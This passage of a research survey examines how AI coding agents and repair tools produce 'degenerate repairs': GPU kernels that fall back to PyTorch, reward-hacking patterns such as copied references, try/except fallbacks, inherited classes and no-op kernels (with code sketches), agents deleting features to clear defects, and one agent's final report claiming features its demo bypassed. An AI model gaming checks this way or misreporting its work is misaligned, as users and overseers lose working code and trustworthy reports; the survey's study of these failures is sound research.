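The rescued kernels, like the later passes in CUDABeaver, may be slow because they come from harder tasks, on which PyTorch may also be difficult to beat.

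Another of Wang and colleagues' measures counts slightly against this explanation. They score each kernel by what appears to be the share of the GPU's peak memory or arithmetic rate that it reaches. Kernels rescued in the second round scored 43.7%, against 62.9% for those already correct, and the gap was similar in the third round. A very fast PyTorch reference would lower a kernel's speedup but not this score, so the rescued kernels seem to have used the hardware less well. But some operations are harder than others to run near the hardware's limit, and this could still account for much of the gap.

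A better test would compare repaired kernels with independently written ones for the same tasks.

### Repaired and independent kernels for the same task

*LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for a model to use a budget of ten candidates per task. Three models were tested on 100 KernelBench tasks, each of which chains several operations. In one condition, a model wrote ten independent candidates. In the other, it revised its work over ten rounds, using feedback from running the code. The researchers kept the fastest correct candidate in each case.

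| Model | Method | Correct | At least as fast as PyTorch | At least twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Independent | 75 | 63 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Repair loop | 100 | 64 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Independent | 90 | 69 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Repair loop | 100 | 62 | 4 |
| GLM-5 | Independent | 87 | 76 | 30 |
| GLM-5 | Repair loop | 100 | 70 | 25 |

With the repair loop, all three models solved every task but produced fewer very fast kernels. Harder tasks can't explain the drop, because each count covers the same 100 tasks and solving one more can't lower the count. The comparison is therefore more informative than GEAK's falling average.

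However, the difference is only four or five tasks per model. Independent attempts also have an advantage when only the fastest one counts, because ten attempts may try ten designs, while a loop tends to stay close to its first design. A loop can therefore end up with slower code without having abandoned a faster design.

One of Zeng and colleagues' examples looks at first like a library fallback. The task is to multiply two matrices, divide the result and apply GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. GPT-5.4's kernel failed because it called a `tanh` function that the installed version of Triton lacked. Calling the equivalent function in another module would have fixed that error. The repaired program instead used PyTorch for the matrix multiplication and Triton only for the division and GELU. It took 8.01 ms, a speedup of 1.00. One of the independent candidates did everything in a single Triton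 kernel and took 2.85 ms, a speedup of 2.82.

Zeng and colleagues print only the faulty GELU lines of the failed version, so we can't tell where its matrix multiplication ran. The repair would be degenerate if it moved the multiplication back to PyTorch, but not if PyTorch was already doing it in the failed version.

The speed gap may also overstate what fusion contributed. The repaired program fused the division and GELU but ran no faster than PyTorch, so those steps can't have taken much of the time. The single-kernel version must have multiplied the matrices nearly three times as fast as PyTorch's library, probably largely by using less precise arithmetic. On this GPU, Triton's matrix product rounds its inputs to a shorter format by default, while PyTorch's does so only if the user enables it.

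Another task is a clearer example of a loop settling on a slow design. The task requires a matrix multiplication followed by four smaller steps. GPT-5.4's first version was correct and took 8.37 ms, with PyTorch doing the multiplication. The next three versions failed with the same output mismatch. The remaining eleven were correct but still used PyTorch for the multiplication, and the best took 8.01 ms.

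After repeated failures, the model went back to the first design it had written, which was slow. In a separate run, Zeng and colleagues' system could discard the repair history and restart from the task and a short summary of what it had learned. Its second candidate in that run was a fully fused kernel, and its third ran in 1.42 ms. The fast design appeared so early that chance may explain much of the difference between the runs. Across all 100 tasks, allowing restarts added only two or three kernels that were at least twice as fast as PyTorch, depending on the model.

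Repair can also produce a faster kernel than independent sampling. On a task that combines a convolution, ReLU and an added bias, GPT-5.4's best independent candidate had a speedup of 0.90. The repair loop fixed an output mismatch and produced a kernel with a speedup of 1.21.

In *Kevin*, repair had a broader advantage. With 128 kernels per task, the trained model reached an average best speedup of 1.10 when it worked in 16 runs of eight turns each, but 0.65 when it wrote 128 independent kernels. The base model, QwQ-32B, also did better with repair, at 0.53 against 0.42. These averages count an unsolved task as zero. However, the trained model solved only slightly more tasks with repair, 82% against 76%, so most of its gain came from faster kernels.

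The feedback in these runs included the speedup of each correct kernel and a reminder that it could be faster. In one published run, a convolution kernel started at 1.06 times PyTorch's speed. The second version failed to compile and the third slowed to 0.61 times, but the fourth reached 1.19 and the seventh 1.93. The loop kept running and measuring speed, so the failed and slow attempts did not settle the final design.

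### Agents that fixed the bug and kept the optimisation

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 32 working scientific programs that run on ordinary CPUs and eight hours to make each one faster. Agents could repeatedly run a public test that checked the output and, for most tasks, reported the running time or speedup. A separate test then scored the final program, and a correct program that was no faster than the original received no credit.

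One task was to solve a system of equations on a three-dimensional grid. An agent using the model Hy3 wrote a direct solver based on mathematical transforms, but the error measure was between 1.6 and 1.9 when it should have been close to zero. The agent kept the direct solver and changed the spacing that the code used to step through one array, after which the error fell below 10⁻¹⁴.

Going back to the supplied solver would also have removed the bug, but it would have given up a large speedup. When Liu and colleagues re-ran another agent's direct solver for this task, it was about 26 times as fast as the original program. The bug was a mistake in index arithmetic, much like the swapped rows and columns in the earlier tiled-kernel example.

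Hy3 also repaired an optimisation in a quantum circuit simulator. Its combined operation gave values that were off by up to 0.644. The agent concluded that the code was applying part of the operation twice and changed the condition that selected the fast path. The change caused a build error, which the agent fixed, and the program later passed the public test.

Liu and colleagues present these cases as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how often agents repair code this well. The researchers also followed 31 runs that each produced at least two correct versions with comparable timings. In 19 runs, the last version was more than 5% faster than the first. But in 11 runs, the last version was more than 5% slower than the fastest one the agent had tested. Most versions were timed only once, so some of these differences may be noise. The histories also leave out incorrect versions, so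 they mix repairs with other changes.

Agents sometimes gave up speed when no test required it. In an airflow simulation, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose a setting that took 4.30 seconds over one that took 3.03, although the faster setting's errors were less than a tenth of the permitted amount. It did so because the errors rose and fell unpredictably as it changed the number of iterations, and it was unsure how the faster setting would behave on other inputs. This was a reasoned choice to favour reliability over speed, not a way around a failing test.

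Accelerate Bench gave an agent no credit for returning to the original algorithm, whereas CUDABeaver's loop stopped as soon as a program was correct. The two Hy3 cases therefore show that agents can preserve an optimisation when speed is the stated goal. They are also better evidence about ordinary applications than the GPU results, although few ordinary projects measure the speed of every change.

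### Copying, falling back and inheriting

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scoring rule in *Kevin* gives an incorrect kernel 0 and a correct one 0.3 plus its speedup over PyTorch. A program that only calls PyTorch therefore scores about 1.3, more than the 0.8 for a genuine kernel that runs at half PyTorch's speed.

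In early experiments, small models such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B often collected this reward without providing a working kernel. These simplified sketches show the copied ReLU and the error handler mentioned earlier, along with a third shortcut:

```python
# Copy the reference
class Copied(Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        return torch.nn.ReLU()(x)

# Fall back to PyTorch on error
class Guarded(Module):
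    def forward(self, x):
        try:
            return my_cuda_relu(x)    # faulty kernel
        except Exception:
            return torch.nn.ReLU()(x)

# Inherit from the reference
class Inherited(Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        return my_cuda_relu(x)

class Inherited(Reference):           # replaces the class above
    pass
```

The last example works because Python replaces the earlier definition with the later one when a file defines the same name twice. The custom code is still in the file, but the program runs the PyTorch reference.

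The researchers' explanation is that these answers were often the only ones to earn a reward. Their training method compares each answer with others for the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 15 of 16 answers fail and the other one copies PyTorch, the copy gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each failed answer gets about −0.26. The copy would get the same advantage if its reward were 0.1 instead of 1.3, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. Training then strongly reinforces copying on the tasks that the model can't yet solve.

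The researchers switched to a stronger base model and gave zero reward to answers that contained certain text. They blocked PyTorch's `torch.nn` and `torch.nn.functional` modules to stop copying, the words `try` and `except` to stop fallbacks, and `pass` to stop inheritance. These rules are crude because legitimate programs can also contain an error handler or the word `pass`. They are easier to justify in training, where wrongly rejecting an answer wastes one sample, than in a project whose code needs proper error handling.

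The stronger model took a subtler shortcut on tasks with several operations, writing kernels for easy steps such as ReLU and leaving the compute-heavy convolution to PyTorch. In response, the researchers gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators.

Only some of this applies to ordinary software. A KernelBench task includes a working reference that the model can copy or inherit from, but someone reporting a bug rarely has a working version of the same function. The error handler applies more directly, because code in almost any language can catch a failure and return a plausible substitute.

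### Six ways to disguise a library call

*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* identifies six patterns of reward hacking:

| Pattern | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the PyTorch operator directly |
| Identity kernel | Lets PyTorch compute the result, then copies it with a custom kernel |
| No-op kernel | Uses custom kernels to add zeros or multiply by ones |
| Unused output | Runs a custom kernel and discards its result |
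| Ghost optimization | Puts the custom kernel in a branch that never runs |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a custom kernel but never calls it |

The developers used two checks against these patterns. One analyses the program without running it. It finds every custom kernel, then follows the names the code refers to, starting from the class that the test calls. If this search reaches no custom kernel, the program gets zero reward.

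This search should catch a forgotten kernel or a plain call to PyTorch. The other four patterns would probably pass, because each refers to a custom kernel somewhere in the code. Even a ghost optimisation would pass, since the search follows names without determining which branch will run.

The second check therefore uses GPT-5 to read the code. The prompt describes the known patterns and allows GPT-5 to report new ones. A model can recognise that adding zeros is pointless, which a search for names can't, but its judgement is less predictable than a fixed rule.

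Fine-tuning raised the share of correct kernels GPT-5 wrote on a single attempt from 43.7% to 77.0%. The share that beat TorchInductor, PyTorch's own compiler, rose only from 14.8% to 21.8%. The developers attribute this smaller gain to a reward that did not strongly favour speed, and to the fine-tuned model solving more of the hard tasks, where large speedups are less likely. The same change in the mix of tasks complicates GEAK's averages.

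### Genuine kernels that do almost nothing

The training environment in *Dr. Kernel* records which Triton kernels run. It also tests each program in both training and evaluation modes, because PyTorch programs can behave differently in the two. One model wrote a layer normalisation kernel but never called it, and its program also skipped the real computation in training mode, which made it look very fast.

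The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with and without this check, then evaluated both versions with the check on. The version trained without it stopped improving after about 50 training steps, while the version trained with it kept producing a larger share of correct kernels that at least matched PyTorch's speed. This is good evidence that shortcuts can displace real learning, although it comes from one model and one training setup.

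An earlier model, AutoTriton, was trained with a weaker rule that did not fully solve the problem. Code earned zero reward if it lacked the marker that declares a Triton kernel, but it did not have to run the kernel. *Dr. Kernel* tested the released model and found that about 10% of its programs on KernelBench's single-operation tasks still used such shortcuts.

*Dr. Kernel* uses the term "lazy optimization" for a program that replaces a trivial step with a custom kernel and leaves the computationally heavy work to PyTorch. In one example, the custom kernel accounted for only 0.014% of the program's GPU time, compared with 86.15% for the custom kernels in a better solution.

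Lazy optimisation also shows up when the speed requirement rises slightly. On KernelBench tasks with several operations, 30.6% of AutoTriton's programs were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch, but only 9.2% were at least 1.2 times as fast. Many programs barely matched PyTorch's speed, as we would expect if PyTorch was still running most of the computation.

The researchers therefore added a term to the reward for the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels:

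reward = 1 + speedup + (time in generated kernels / total GPU time)

This applies only to correct programs, and the speedup term can't exceed 3. The researchers also filtered the training samples, dropping programs whose own kernels took less than 30% of the GPU time, keeping those above 40%, and keeping a growing share of those in between. The two changes together substantially raised the share of programs that were at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch, while a separate fix for unstable training did not.

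The final 8-billion-parameter model reached that speed on 20.0% of attempts at the multi-operation tasks, up from 5.6% before reinforcement learning. When PyTorch's compiler had already optimised the reference, the model's rate fell to 0.8% and GPT-5's fell from 28.6% to 3.6%. Most of the apparent gains therefore depended on comparing the kernels with uncompiled PyTorch.

### What the rewards pay for

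The rewards in these training runs can be compared using the three invented repairs from the opening example. Their speedups were 1.25, 0.17 and 1.0. For this comparison, the repair that calls the library also runs a token kernel. The calculation assumes that all three repairs pass the checks for hacking and that every reward formula uses the same reference time.

| Result | *Kevin* | GPT-5 fine-tuning | *Dr. Kernel*, basic | *Dr. Kernel*, with GPU-time term |
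|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still failing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A: corrects the index | 1.55 | 0.61 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| B: removes the tiling | 0.47 | 0.35 | 1.17 | 2.17 |
| C: calls the library | 1.30 | 0.55 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The GPT-5 column uses that project's published formula, which combines correctness and speedup into a number between 0 and 1. Each formula gives the proper repair the highest reward but also rewards the degenerate ones. If a model can't find the indexing bug, either shortcut earns it more than continuing to fail.

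Without the GPU-time term, the library call gets a much higher reward than the untiled kernel. Adding the term reverses their order, because the untiled kernel is custom code and uses nearly all of the GPU time. The researchers argue that a model can't gain by writing inefficient code, because the speedup term will still dominate. That is true for large speedups, but the speedups of two programs no faster than the reference differ by at most 1, and the GPU-time term can also add up to 1.

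Preferring the untiled kernel makes sense for teaching a model to write kernels. It would be less helpful in a repair loop, where the user needs the tiling back and a slow custom kernel may be worse than a library call. The sample filter in *Dr. Kernel* would also keep the untiled kernel and discard the library call with its token kernel.

### First attempts or repairs?

GEAK, *LLM4LLM* and *Accelerate Bench* all include repairs that followed a failed attempt, and in each case the model was fixing its own code. The evidence from training is harder to classify because a model can take the same shortcut on its first attempt or after several failures.

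Some of the shortcuts in *Kevin* were not repairs, because the 7-billion-parameter model learned to hack its reward even in training runs with only one turn per task, where it had no earlier error to respond to. Later runs used four turns, but the published examples of copying, fallback and inheritance leave out the preceding attempts, so it is unclear whether those shortcuts were repairs. The error handler does respond to a failure, but one that occurs when the program runs, and the model may have written the handler on its first attempt.

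The six patterns from the GPT-5 fine-tuning project could have come from first attempts, revisions or both. Its developers describe training episodes in which the model can test a kernel and revise it, but they also say that using tools during training is still work in progress.

The *Dr. Kernel* model had up to three turns and received error messages between them, so it may well have introduced some of its shortcuts while repairing earlier attempts. The comparison with and without the hacking check measures performance on the third turn, so it doesn't show when a shortcut first appeared.

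A model that learns during training to call PyTorch when it can't write a kernel might do the same when it can't fix one. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same broken kernels before and after this training and counting how often its repairs call a library instead of fixing the kernel.

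## Deleted features and lost functions in ordinary software

If anyone notices a degenerate repair in ordinary software, such as a compression tool or a web service, it is usually because the program no longer does something it used to do. Researchers found many such repairs years before language models wrote patches, and coding agents now produce some too.

### Patches that only deleted code

GenProg, an early repair tool for C programs, copies and deletes existing statements and favours the versions that pass more tests. In 2012 its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in real software, including PHP and the image library libtiff. Qi, Long and colleagues re-ran the tests on patches from GenProg and two similar tools, then examined every patch that passed (*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, 2015).

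| Tool | Patches examined | Pass the tests | Correct | Pass, but equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

The last column counts passing patches that have the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or as making a function or the whole program stop early. It overlaps with the column of correct patches, because deleting code is sometimes the right fix.

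About 300 of the GenProg patches failed tests that GenProg should already have run. Qi and colleagues traced this to faulty test scripts. For libtiff, 73 of 78 scripts didn't check the program's output, only that it ended without reporting an error. For PHP, the harness used the patched copy of PHP to run the test script, so a patch that crashed PHP could pass.

Nearly all of the 110 patches that did pass worked by removing functionality. Often, only one test used a feature and that test triggered a bug in it, so removing the feature made the whole suite pass. The patches for one gzip defect left the program unable to decompress ordinary files. Others deleted a faulty overflow check in libtiff, which reopened a security hole that a remote attacker could use to run code.

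This was less widespread than the raw counts suggest. The 110 patches cover only 18 defects, because GenProg ran several times on each one. In 36 of the 105 cases, the developers had deliberately changed what the program did, so there was no bug to fix.

Qi and colleagues also repaired the scripts, added a test that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It found 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it found none.

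Better tests therefore removed the bad repairs without producing good ones. One likely reason is that GenProg could seldom build the right fix. A later tool's search space included correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could have built only 3 of those. A language model can write code that the program doesn't already contain, so a stronger test is more likely to lead it to a real repair.

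### A tool that can only delete

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair tool that only removes functionality. It can delete a statement or block, make an `if` condition always true or always false, or insert an early return. These edits gave it fewer than 1,700 candidate patches per defect.

Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 of the 105 defects, compared with 18 for GenProg. Its patches were correct for 3 defects, and GenProg's for 2. In two of Kali's three correct cases, the developers had also fixed the problem by deleting an `if` statement.

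This result reflects the tests as much as the tools. For about a quarter of the defects, a program with no information about the software's purpose could pass the test suite by removing functionality, and in 24 of those 27 cases the removal was wrong. Neither Kali nor GenProg had any training or instructions that could have encouraged shortcuts, so choosing patches by their test results was enough to produce them.

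### Agents that delete the feature under review

Unlike GenProg, a language model can usually work out what a feature is for by reading its code. Wynter's experiment shows that this doesn't reliably stop the model from deleting the feature.

Wynter prepared 30 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, for ten open-source projects. Each added a small feature. Five were correct, and the other 25 contained 31 planted defects. Most of the defects broke a project rule, such as one against importing web interface code into code that handles data storage. Three Claude models reviewed each pull request five times, with instructions to fix any problems it introduced and to keep the change minimal, giving 125 runs per model on the defective pull requests.

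| Model, from smallest to largest | Repaired | Feature removed | Defect remained | "Defect gone" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 35 | 13 | 77 | 38% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 59 | 31 | 35 | 72% |
| Fable 5.1 | 56 | 44 | 25 | 80% |

The "defect gone" score adds the first two columns, so an agent gets full credit for deleting the feature. Fable 5.1 scored highest, but it removed the defect and kept the feature in only 45% of runs, slightly less often than the smaller and much cheaper Sonnet 5.5.

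Haiku 4.5 deleted the fewest features but also removed the fewest defects. Among the runs that removed the defect, 27% of Haiku's, 34% of Sonnet's and 44% of Fable's did so by deleting a feature. Wynter suggests that a more capable agent may be more willing to make large changes, but did not test this. Three models from one developer are too few to establish a trend.

Many of the deletions involved rules about how parts of a project may depend on one another. Fable removed the feature in 24 of 45 runs on pull requests involving such rules. The defect was usually in a file the pull request had added, and deleting that file is a quick way to follow an instruction to fix whatever the pull request broke. Fable also removed the feature in 5 of 25 runs on the correct pull requests, which had nothing to fix.

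The scoring program counts a feature as removed if the agent deleted or emptied a file, or undid a renaming that was the point of the pull request. It misses some deletions, because a run in which the agent deletes one file but leaves a defect in another counts only as "defect remained". Wynter also compiled the repaired versions and looked for features that agents had removed while keeping the file. Only three of Haiku's repairs and two of Sonnet's in the table failed this inspection, so the "repaired" column is fairly reliable.

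Some deletions may not have been degenerate repairs. A human reviewer can reasonably reject a feature that breaks the project's structure, and an agent might delete such a feature and explain why. The scores are based only on the final code, so they don't distinguish an agent that openly rejected the feature from one that reported the problem as fixed.

The agents could not run tests, so the experiment shows that they delete features to resolve a complaint, but it doesn't show that failing tests cause the deletions. Running tests might have prevented some deletions of features that had their own tests. But Wynter notes that most of the planted features had no observable behaviour to test, so an ordinary test suite would probably have missed their removal.

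### Telling the agent that a file is missing

Wynter also gave the agents findings from CodeAssure, a commercial program that checks code against a project's rules. Each finding gave the location of a violation and described what a repair should achieve. CodeAssure can also report that a file added by the pull request has disappeared, and the agent then gets one more session to fix the problem. Wynter ran the experiment both with and without this deletion check.

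| Model | Removed, no checker | Removed, deletion check off | Removed, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Precise findings did not reliably prevent deletion. With them, Fable made far fewer removals, Sonnet made about as many, and Haiku made a few more. The instructions also differed between the first column and the other two, because an agent with a checker had to fix the listed findings instead of reviewing the whole change.

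The last two columns are easier to compare because they differ only in the deletion check. With the check on, feature deletions fell sharply for all three models, while the share of runs that got rid of the defect hardly changed. Most of the agents that would have deleted a feature must therefore have found another way to remove the defect.

Some of those rewrites did not compile. When only repairs that compiled and kept the feature count as successes, the check raised the success rate by 15 percentage points for Haiku and 21 for Sonnet. Fable's gain was 8 points, which could easily be chance, and nine of its rewrites in one project failed to compile. Since the agents had no compiler, these failures may be a poor guide to how the agents would perform in a normal setup. The check also raised the average cost of a run by between 13% and 42%.

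An agent could still remove a function without removing its file. One Haiku run emptied the file, which the deletion check did not detect. In 21 Python repairs across all the conditions, the agent kept the file but deleted a validator, which checks incoming data. The validator relied on an import that a project rule forbade, so deleting the validator satisfied the rule. The deletion check was on for eight of these repairs.

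An earlier study by Wynter restricted deletion more directly. Agents needed a person's approval to delete a file, and no one was available to approve deletions. They repaired 91% to 100% of the changes, depending on the setup. The changes were different and the Sonnet model was older, so we can't tell how much of that success came from blocking deletion.

Wynter works for the company that sells CodeAssure, and the high rate of deletion without it is a reason to buy it. The study has some protection against bias because Wynter wrote the defects and scoring rules before the runs, used a separate program to score them, and published the outcome of every run. But the same team built the scoring program and the checker, and outsiders can see the agents' changes only under a confidentiality agreement. The checker also had each project's rules, including the types of rule that the planted defects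 broke, an advantage it would often lack in practice.

### Working demos with unused libraries

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild a table component from React, a framework for web interfaces, as a reusable library for Angular, another such framework. The agents used GitHub Copilot's command-line tool with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and were given tests they could run as often as they liked.

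A set of 222 browser tests checked behaviour such as sorting rows and resizing columns. Browser tests need a page to act on, so these ran on a demo application that was supposed to use the library. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run the tests and see which ones failed, but couldn't read their code. In the other six, it had no access to the tests.

When the agents had no access to the tests, their libraries passed between 148 and 189 of them. With access, the libraries from 11 of the 12 runs passed 221 or 222. In the twelfth run, GPT-5.5 never ran the tests, and its library passed 161.

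Ma and colleagues then checked whether the demo got four functions from the library: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. In 7 of the 12 runs with access, the demo had its own version of at least one, for a total of 20 cases. In 12 of these cases, the library contained the function but the demo never called it, much like the "forgotten kernel" in GPU code. In the other 8, the library had no working version.

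To confirm which library functions the demo used, the researchers replaced functions with versions that did nothing and reran the tests. In one of GPT-5.5's runs, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change to a Claude library that the demo did use made 12 of the 29 tests fail. Disabling the 12 unused functions never changed the results.

The agents' final messages did not mention the problem. In one run, GPT-5.5 put everything into a single 1,758-line file with no library. Its final message said it had implemented "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" and that all the tests passed. A user who read that message and tried the demo would have had little reason to look further.

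The comparison with the six runs without tests is weaker than it looks. Those agents left no demo that the tests could use, so Ma and colleagues wrote one for each library and made it call the library's functions, which meant an unused library could hardly turn up. A fairer comparison is how often the library lacked a function altogether. This happened in 8 of 48 cases when the agents had access to the tests and in 1 of 24 when they didn't. All 8 came from three runs, so the difference is only suggestive.

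Passing the tests did not require the shortcut. Claude reached 222 in all six of its runs with access to the tests, and in four of them the demo used the library for all four functions. GPT-5.5 bypassed its library in all five runs in which it used the tests. Even Claude's better runs lost some quality that the tests didn't measure. Claude wrote its own unit tests and prepared the library for publication only when it had no access to the tests.

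These agents started from an empty project rather than repairing someone else's working code, but they tested and corrected their code many times. Claude ran the tests as many as 114 times in one run. The task mainly asked for a reusable library, which agents sometimes abandoned while passing nearly every test.

### Deleting too much and changing too much

*From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to everyday repair by studying regression bugs, which break something that used to work. The researchers collected 200 of these bugs from Java and Python projects and asked GPT-4o, now an old model, to fix them. In the most successful setup, the model received the faulty function, the failing test and the change that had introduced the bug, followed by test results over several rounds. Its patches passed the tests for 107 bugs but correctly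 fixed only 39.

At least one of the wrong patches clearly deleted a feature. A method that should have calculated a minimum calculated a maximum in two places, one of them inside a block that runs only if a certain file exists. GPT-4o corrected the error outside the block and deleted the block itself. The tests never created the file, so the deletion did not affect their results.

Another patch, by GPT-4o, undid an earlier fix. The developers of a ZIP library had made it skip entries with a stated size of zero, to prevent errors with certain archives. But some valid archives give the real size later in the file, so the library read only one entry out of six. The developers solved this by narrowing the condition, while GPT-4o removed it entirely. The failing test then passed, but the library lost its protection against the earlier errors.

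Ho and colleagues sorted 59 of GPT-4o's failures into four groups:

| Type of failure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | 26 | 44.07% |
| Wrong patch that weak tests accepted | 14 | 23.73% |
| Necessary information missing from the prompt | 12 | 20.34% |
| Over-repair | 7 | 11.86% |

The deleted block belongs to the second group. Over-repair means changing much more than the bug requires, and in the main example the model added code rather than simplifying it. A program that reads messages from GPS trackers needed one check that enough data remained before it read a value. GPT-4o added six checks across four reads. One of them could make the program skip reading a timestamp without moving past it, so it would then read part of the timestamp as a status code. The tests passed because none covered an incomplete message.

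Neither percentage measures the rate of degenerate repair. The second group includes any wrong patch that happened to pass the tests, and over-repair includes removing correct code as well as adding unnecessary code. The researchers also sampled separately by whether the patch passed and how many rounds it took, so the percentages may not match those among all failures.

The study gives some evidence about repair loops. When GPT-4o had no information about the earlier change, feedback raised the number of bugs on which it passed the tests from 35 to 60 out of 150 Java bugs, but the number of correct patches rose only from 13 to 18. Ho and colleagues suggest that repeated feedback may lead the model to fit its patches to the tests. That seems plausible, although many of the wrong patches may have had faults unrelated to simplification.

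Ho and colleagues also ran a Java version of Kali on the same 150 bugs, and none of its patches passed the tests. This result probably reflects limits of the tool or its settings as well as the strength of the tests, so it doesn't establish that deletion rarely satisfies them. GPT-4o's ZIP patch removed a condition, and the Java version should have been able to find something similar, since Kali can get much the same effect by forcing a condition to be false.

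### When agents keep code they should delete

These deletions seem to conflict with the earlier finding by Ebrahimi and colleagues that models delete less code than human developers do. *The check was never checking*, a post on jonno.nz, reports that models in that study edited the right file for more than 92% of the deletions that a correct fix required. But they often left the old code in place. In the typical result the post describes, the agent wraps the old code in a condition instead of removing it.

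Both findings could be true because the studies looked at different kinds of code. Ebrahimi and colleagues studied established code, which other parts of a program may depend on. In Wynter's experiment, most deletions removed files that the pull request had just added and that little other code was likely to use. An agent that avoids breaking existing behaviour might be too reluctant to delete old code and too willing to delete new code. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, for example by planting the same defect in an old file and a new one.

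### Reports from developers

*Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* (February 2026), a developer's account, reports that agents look for the smallest patch that passes the current tests instead of reconsidering the design. It also reports that an agent could still do a decent job with supervision and enough rounds. A minimal patch is often what a project needs, so the account describes a habit that can lead to degenerate repair more than a clear case of it.

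Functions can also break by accident during a large change, without any attempt to get past a failing test. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a change in March that touched every page of a web application built with Claude. It broke several things, and a test exposed the first within 31 seconds. But the tests did not properly cover posting, the application's central function, so a fault there could have gone unnoticed.

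Such reports don't show how often these failures occur, because they don't count the repairs that went well. They are also likely to overrepresent failures, since developers have more reason to write about an agent that broke an application than about one that fixed a bug.

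## Why failing tests favour simpler code

Degenerate repairs occur in GPU kernels, in coding agents' work on ordinary software, and in patches from older tools that contained no language model, so they are unlikely to have a single cause. Four explanations each fit part of the evidence. An error message appears when a test fails but not when an optimisation is lost. Finding a bug can be harder than rewriting the code around it. Training may have rewarded the model for passing tests by any means. The prompt may also demand passing tests without giving the model an acceptable way to report failure.

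All four could be true at once. They point to different remedies, though, so it matters how much each one contributes.

### Errors produce messages and lost speed does not

Repair loops send back details of compiler errors and wrong outputs, but when a repair removes the tiling, most report only that the tests passed. Wang and colleagues blame this imbalance for GEAK's correct but slow kernels. They argue that errors are explicit and local, while speed depends on decisions about the whole kernel, such as tiling and memory layout. Current feedback, they say, doesn't contain enough information to make those decisions.

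Reporting the speed would not fully solve that problem, because a speedup of 0.08 shows that something is badly wrong but not what to change. Still, the *Kevin* runs did report speed, and in one of them a kernel slowed down during repair and then recovered.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from deleted features. When Wynter's deletion check reported a missing file and gave the agent another session, Sonnet 5.5's feature removals fell from 29 to 2 and Fable 5.1's from 17 to 0. The agents could evidently find another repair once they learned that the first one had removed a file.

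But tests that don't check speed accept fast repairs as well as slow ones, so something else must make the slow ones more likely.

### Finding the bug can be harder than rewriting the code

A model must locate the fault to make a targeted repair, but it can rewrite the code without doing so, and models have practised writing working code far more than locating faults. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measured the difference by planting up to four single-line bugs in working programs and telling nine models to fix them with minimal edits.

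The two scores were precision, roughly the share of edited lines that the repair needed, and recall, the share of planted bugs that the model fixed. A model that changes ten lines to fix a one-line bug has a precision of 10%.

| Model | Passes the tests | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79.0% | 45.0% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1% | 39.7% | 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 71.8% | 81.4% |
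| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 70.3% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests about equally often, but most of the lines GPT-5.1-Codex edited did not need to change. Among newer models tested on larger bugs, GPT-5.5 passed more tasks than Claude Opus 4.7 (84.3% compared with 75.8%) but had lower precision (60.9% compared with 77.8%).

Giving models extra attempts in a repair loop raised the pass rate, whether or not they saw test results and error messages, but the precision of their edits stayed flat or fell. The researchers conclude that models often respond to an error by rewriting more of the program.

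However, a model can edit too much without simplifying the code. The researchers inspected repairs that passed the tests but edited more than necessary. The most common fault was changing code that already worked, and only 7.8% regenerated the whole program. The scores also don't show whether any of these programs became slower. Rewriting optimised code still risks losing the optimisation, because the model has to get it right again.

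A model with low precision may still have been able to find the bug. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision dropped by 40 percentage points when the prompt no longer asked for minimal edits, so some of its rewriting was default behaviour. In Wynter's experiment, Sonnet 5.5 deleted about as many features when a checker gave it the exact location of each violation as when it had to find the violations itself.

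### A small model of the choice

A calculation with invented numbers shows how an easier rewrite can win without any preference for simple code. Suppose a model can try to diagnose the bug, which succeeds with a chance of 0.2 per attempt, or write a simple replacement, which passes the tests with a chance of 0.5. If each attempt succeeds with chance q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

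1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Strategy | Correct within five attempts | Correct and fast enough within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose the bug | 67% | 67% |
| Write a simple replacement | 97% | 23% |

The last column shows the case where every diagnosed repair clears the performance gate but only one rewrite in ten does. Each rewrite attempt then has a 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 chance of success, so diagnosis becomes the better strategy. The two strategies do equally well when 40% of rewrites clear the gate.

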